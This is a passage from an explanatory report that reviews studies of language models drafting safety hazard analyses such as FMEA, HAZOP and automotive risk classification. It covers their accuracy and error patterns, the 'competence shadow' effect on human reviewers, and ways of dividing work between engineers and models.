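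The lists also had strange gaps and suggestions. One expert noted that the fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, a major component that needs regular inspection. Another objected to a suggestion to build eye protection into a hammer. A third found the advice so general that it would apply equally to a steak, a car or an aeroplane. The experts were a small group of volunteers who rated only ChatGPT's work, so we don't know how they would have rated a human analyst's table.

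A table can closely resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping diagram and asked each for a complete hazard and operability study. The worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's version, but only 19 to 37 percent of the accident scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so at most about 13 would be valid. Most of the proposed safeguards were procedures, which a reviewer should already be watching for.

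The benchmark by Wu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on scoring. Its cases all involve the same malfunction, a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. A model describes what could happen, then rates how severe it would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, these three ratings determine a risk class. The classes run from QM, which needs only ordinary quality management, through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

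Wu and colleagues tested nine models, and the best scored 0.261 out of 1 for the risk class. The measure, macro-F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and weights rare and common classes equally. A program that applied a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The most common errors were in judging whether people could avoid the accident. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. Experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned class B, but the model rated it almost unavoidable and assigned class D.

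Asking the models to explain their reasoning first made their risk classifications worse. They put 41 percent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C into QM, compared with 14.9 percent when they weren't asked to explain first. These are the dangerous errors, because a hazard in QM gets no special safety work. A long explanation is therefore not a reason to trust a score more.

The researchers describe the models' accounts of hazards as plausible, but the accounts also did badly, scoring only about 0.2 out of 1 for getting the chain of events right, although the models usually identified the people at risk correctly. Another language model did the marking, and its marks agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Some of the marking may still have been harsh, because the expert's answer in one published example mentions a downhill road, while the printed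 scenario gives no slope.

Models can do much better on a narrower task when they are trained on examples from the same organisation. In the study by Esposito and Palagiano, an ordinary model classified 52.5 percent of the security excerpts correctly, worse than any of the seven experts. A version trained further on the company's own excerpts reached 90 percent and beat six of the experts. It took 18 seconds, while the experts took 7 to 15 minutes. But it only chose among the same three possible answers, so the result doesn't show that it could draft a hazard table.

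*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, used 193 scenarios and a broader task that also required identifying the specific threats and remedies. Two human experts were more accurate than the models, but the models were faster and their answers were easier to act on. Models that could look up relevant documents made up the least information and were good at finding hidden risks.

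A reviewer also cannot correct a model's scores with a fixed adjustment, because the errors go in both directions. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, the models' average risk number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher number when two models scored the same failure differently. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), by contrast, five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than senior experts and specialists did.

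Newer models may do better than these results suggest, so it matters which ones the researchers tested.

| Study | Kind of analysis | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Esposito and Palagiano | Preliminary security risk analysis | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with and without extra training |
| Esposito and colleagues | Full security risk analysis | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with variants |
| Collier and colleagues | Product FMEA | ChatGPT 3.5 |
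| Lee and colleagues | Hazard and operability study | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini |
| Nair and colleagues | Radiotherapy FMEA | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning 14B, OpenAI's oss-120B |
| Wu and colleagues | Automotive hazard analysis and risk assessment | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, two Qwen3.5 models, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 |

The product study is the most out of date, since its researchers collected ChatGPT's answers in November 2023. But the models in the automotive benchmark are several generations newer and still scored risks badly, so it would be unwise to assume the problem has gone away.

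### The competence shadow

Even a fairly good draft could make the final analysis worse, if it changes what the humans look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this happens in four ways when engineers review a table that a model wrote:

- they think within the draft's categories
- they spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for others
- they doubt any hazard they find that the draft doesn't include
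- managers see how quickly the draft appeared and allow less time for the analysis.

Siddique turns this into arithmetic. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards, and a model finds 65 percent. The engineer then reviews the model's draft, and the four effects multiply the engineer's ability to find anything else by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

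The engineer finds only about 9 percent of what the model missed, so together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

or 68 percent, well below the 85 percent the engineer would have found alone.

This is a theory. Siddique chose the numbers as plausible illustrations and notes that nobody has measured them in safety work. The 0.3 looks especially harsh because it implies that someone who spends 30 percent of the time searching finds 30 percent as much, when people usually find the easiest hazards first. The closest experimental evidence Siddique cites is a field trial with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't analysing hazards, so the trial makes the theory more plausible but doesn't confirm its figures.

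The same model gives estimates for other ways of dividing the work.

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85 percent |
| Model drafts, engineer reviews | 68 percent |
| Engineers analyse, model does only the paperwork | 84 percent |
| Independent lists, merged afterwards | 88 percent |
| Engineer first, then model looks for gaps | 90 percent |

The figure for independent lists isn't comparable with the others, because it assumes three engineers instead of one. Under that formula, the result would fall only from 87.9 to 87.8 percent if the language model found nothing. With one engineer, the formula gives 84 percent, which is less than the same engineer finds alone. That can't be right, because adding a second list never removes anything from the first. The error arises because Siddique applies a penalty for shared blind spots to merged lists but not to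 the engineer alone. The table therefore can't show whether it is better to merge independent lists or have the human work first.

### Human first, model first or separate lists

A team can save time by having a language model write the first draft. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT to draft risk analyses for four types of industrial machine, including motorised gates and printing presses. The drafts agreed completely with the reference analyses after an expert had corrected them over several rounds, and ChatGPT also suggested some extra scenarios. This shows that an expert can steer a model to a known answer. A team analysing a new aircraft has no reference analysis to compare the draft with, so it might stop as soon as the draft looks finished.

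The radiotherapy study is the best example of working human first, since experts had done two analyses before anyone used a model. The extra search was useful, but the team had to filter the results. Of the 190 failures the models suggested, the team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The experts scored the rest without looking at the models' scores, a sensible way to keep their judgement independent.

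Separate lists also have some support. Collier and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity and found that each tool covered somewhat different hazards, although merging the results by hand was very laborious. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) asked safety and security experts how they would use a model to assess forestry machines. The experts wanted it partly to check whether their own assessment had missed anything. All 12 participants then tried the older Llama 2 7B model for 10 to 15 minutes each, which is too short to test whether the check works.

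Using a model only for paperwork avoids most of these problems. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory had GPT-4o draft a chapter describing a nuclear test site. The chapter contained no hazard analysis. Expert reviewers considered it an acceptable first draft, and the laboratory expects such drafts to save about half the effort, though this has not been measured. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' safety concepts with those of experienced engineers and also considers models promising for documentation and traceability.

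No experiment has compared all these arrangements on the same system with equal hours. For the aircraft, a cautious team would first finish its own table and save a copy that nobody may edit. Someone would then give a model the same description, but not the table, and ask for a separate list. After merging the two, the team can show the model the result and ask what is missing. The team should score every new row itself and record why it rejected any suggestion. The model costs almost nothing to run, so most of the expense is paying people to sort its suggestions.

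### Extra checks for a model's draft

If the reviewer learns that a model drafted all 36 rows for the aircraft and two engineers edited them, the ordinary checks still apply. But the hour the reviewer spends listing hazards without looking at the table becomes more important, because there may have been no independent search. If several hazards are missing from the table, the team should repeat the search with people who haven't seen the draft.

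Siddique suggests that assessors ask how people and the model divided each part of the work, whether the model is good enough for that arrangement, and where the hazards came from. Under the theory, a model that drafts first is good enough only if it finds a certain share of the hazards alone; otherwise the result will be worse than an engineer's own work. Siddique puts this share at 74 percent, but that seems to be a mistake, since the formula gives 84 percent under the same assumptions. To show that the model reaches either figure, the team would need evidence from similar systems, which it probably doesn't have.

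Some errors are particular to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, warn that tools built on these models may cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, write requirements too vague to test, and leave no record of how they produced a result. They built a tool for STPA that checks for these problems. It doesn't produce a final PDF while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason. A reviewer without such a tool can look up each standard and ask for the prompts, the source documents, and the name and version of the model.

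The number of entries is a poor measure of an analysis's quality. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system when run with models from five vendors, and a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. In an earlier trial, reported in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini do STPA and a related method without help and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

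A reviewer can find generic rows quickly by checking whether they would also apply to a different system. "The battery overheats and causes a fire; follow the manufacturer's charging instructions" is just as true of a laptop or an electric scooter, while the team's own row for H2 applies to neither. If most of the 36 rows would apply to a scooter, the reviewer should send the table back before checking the scores.
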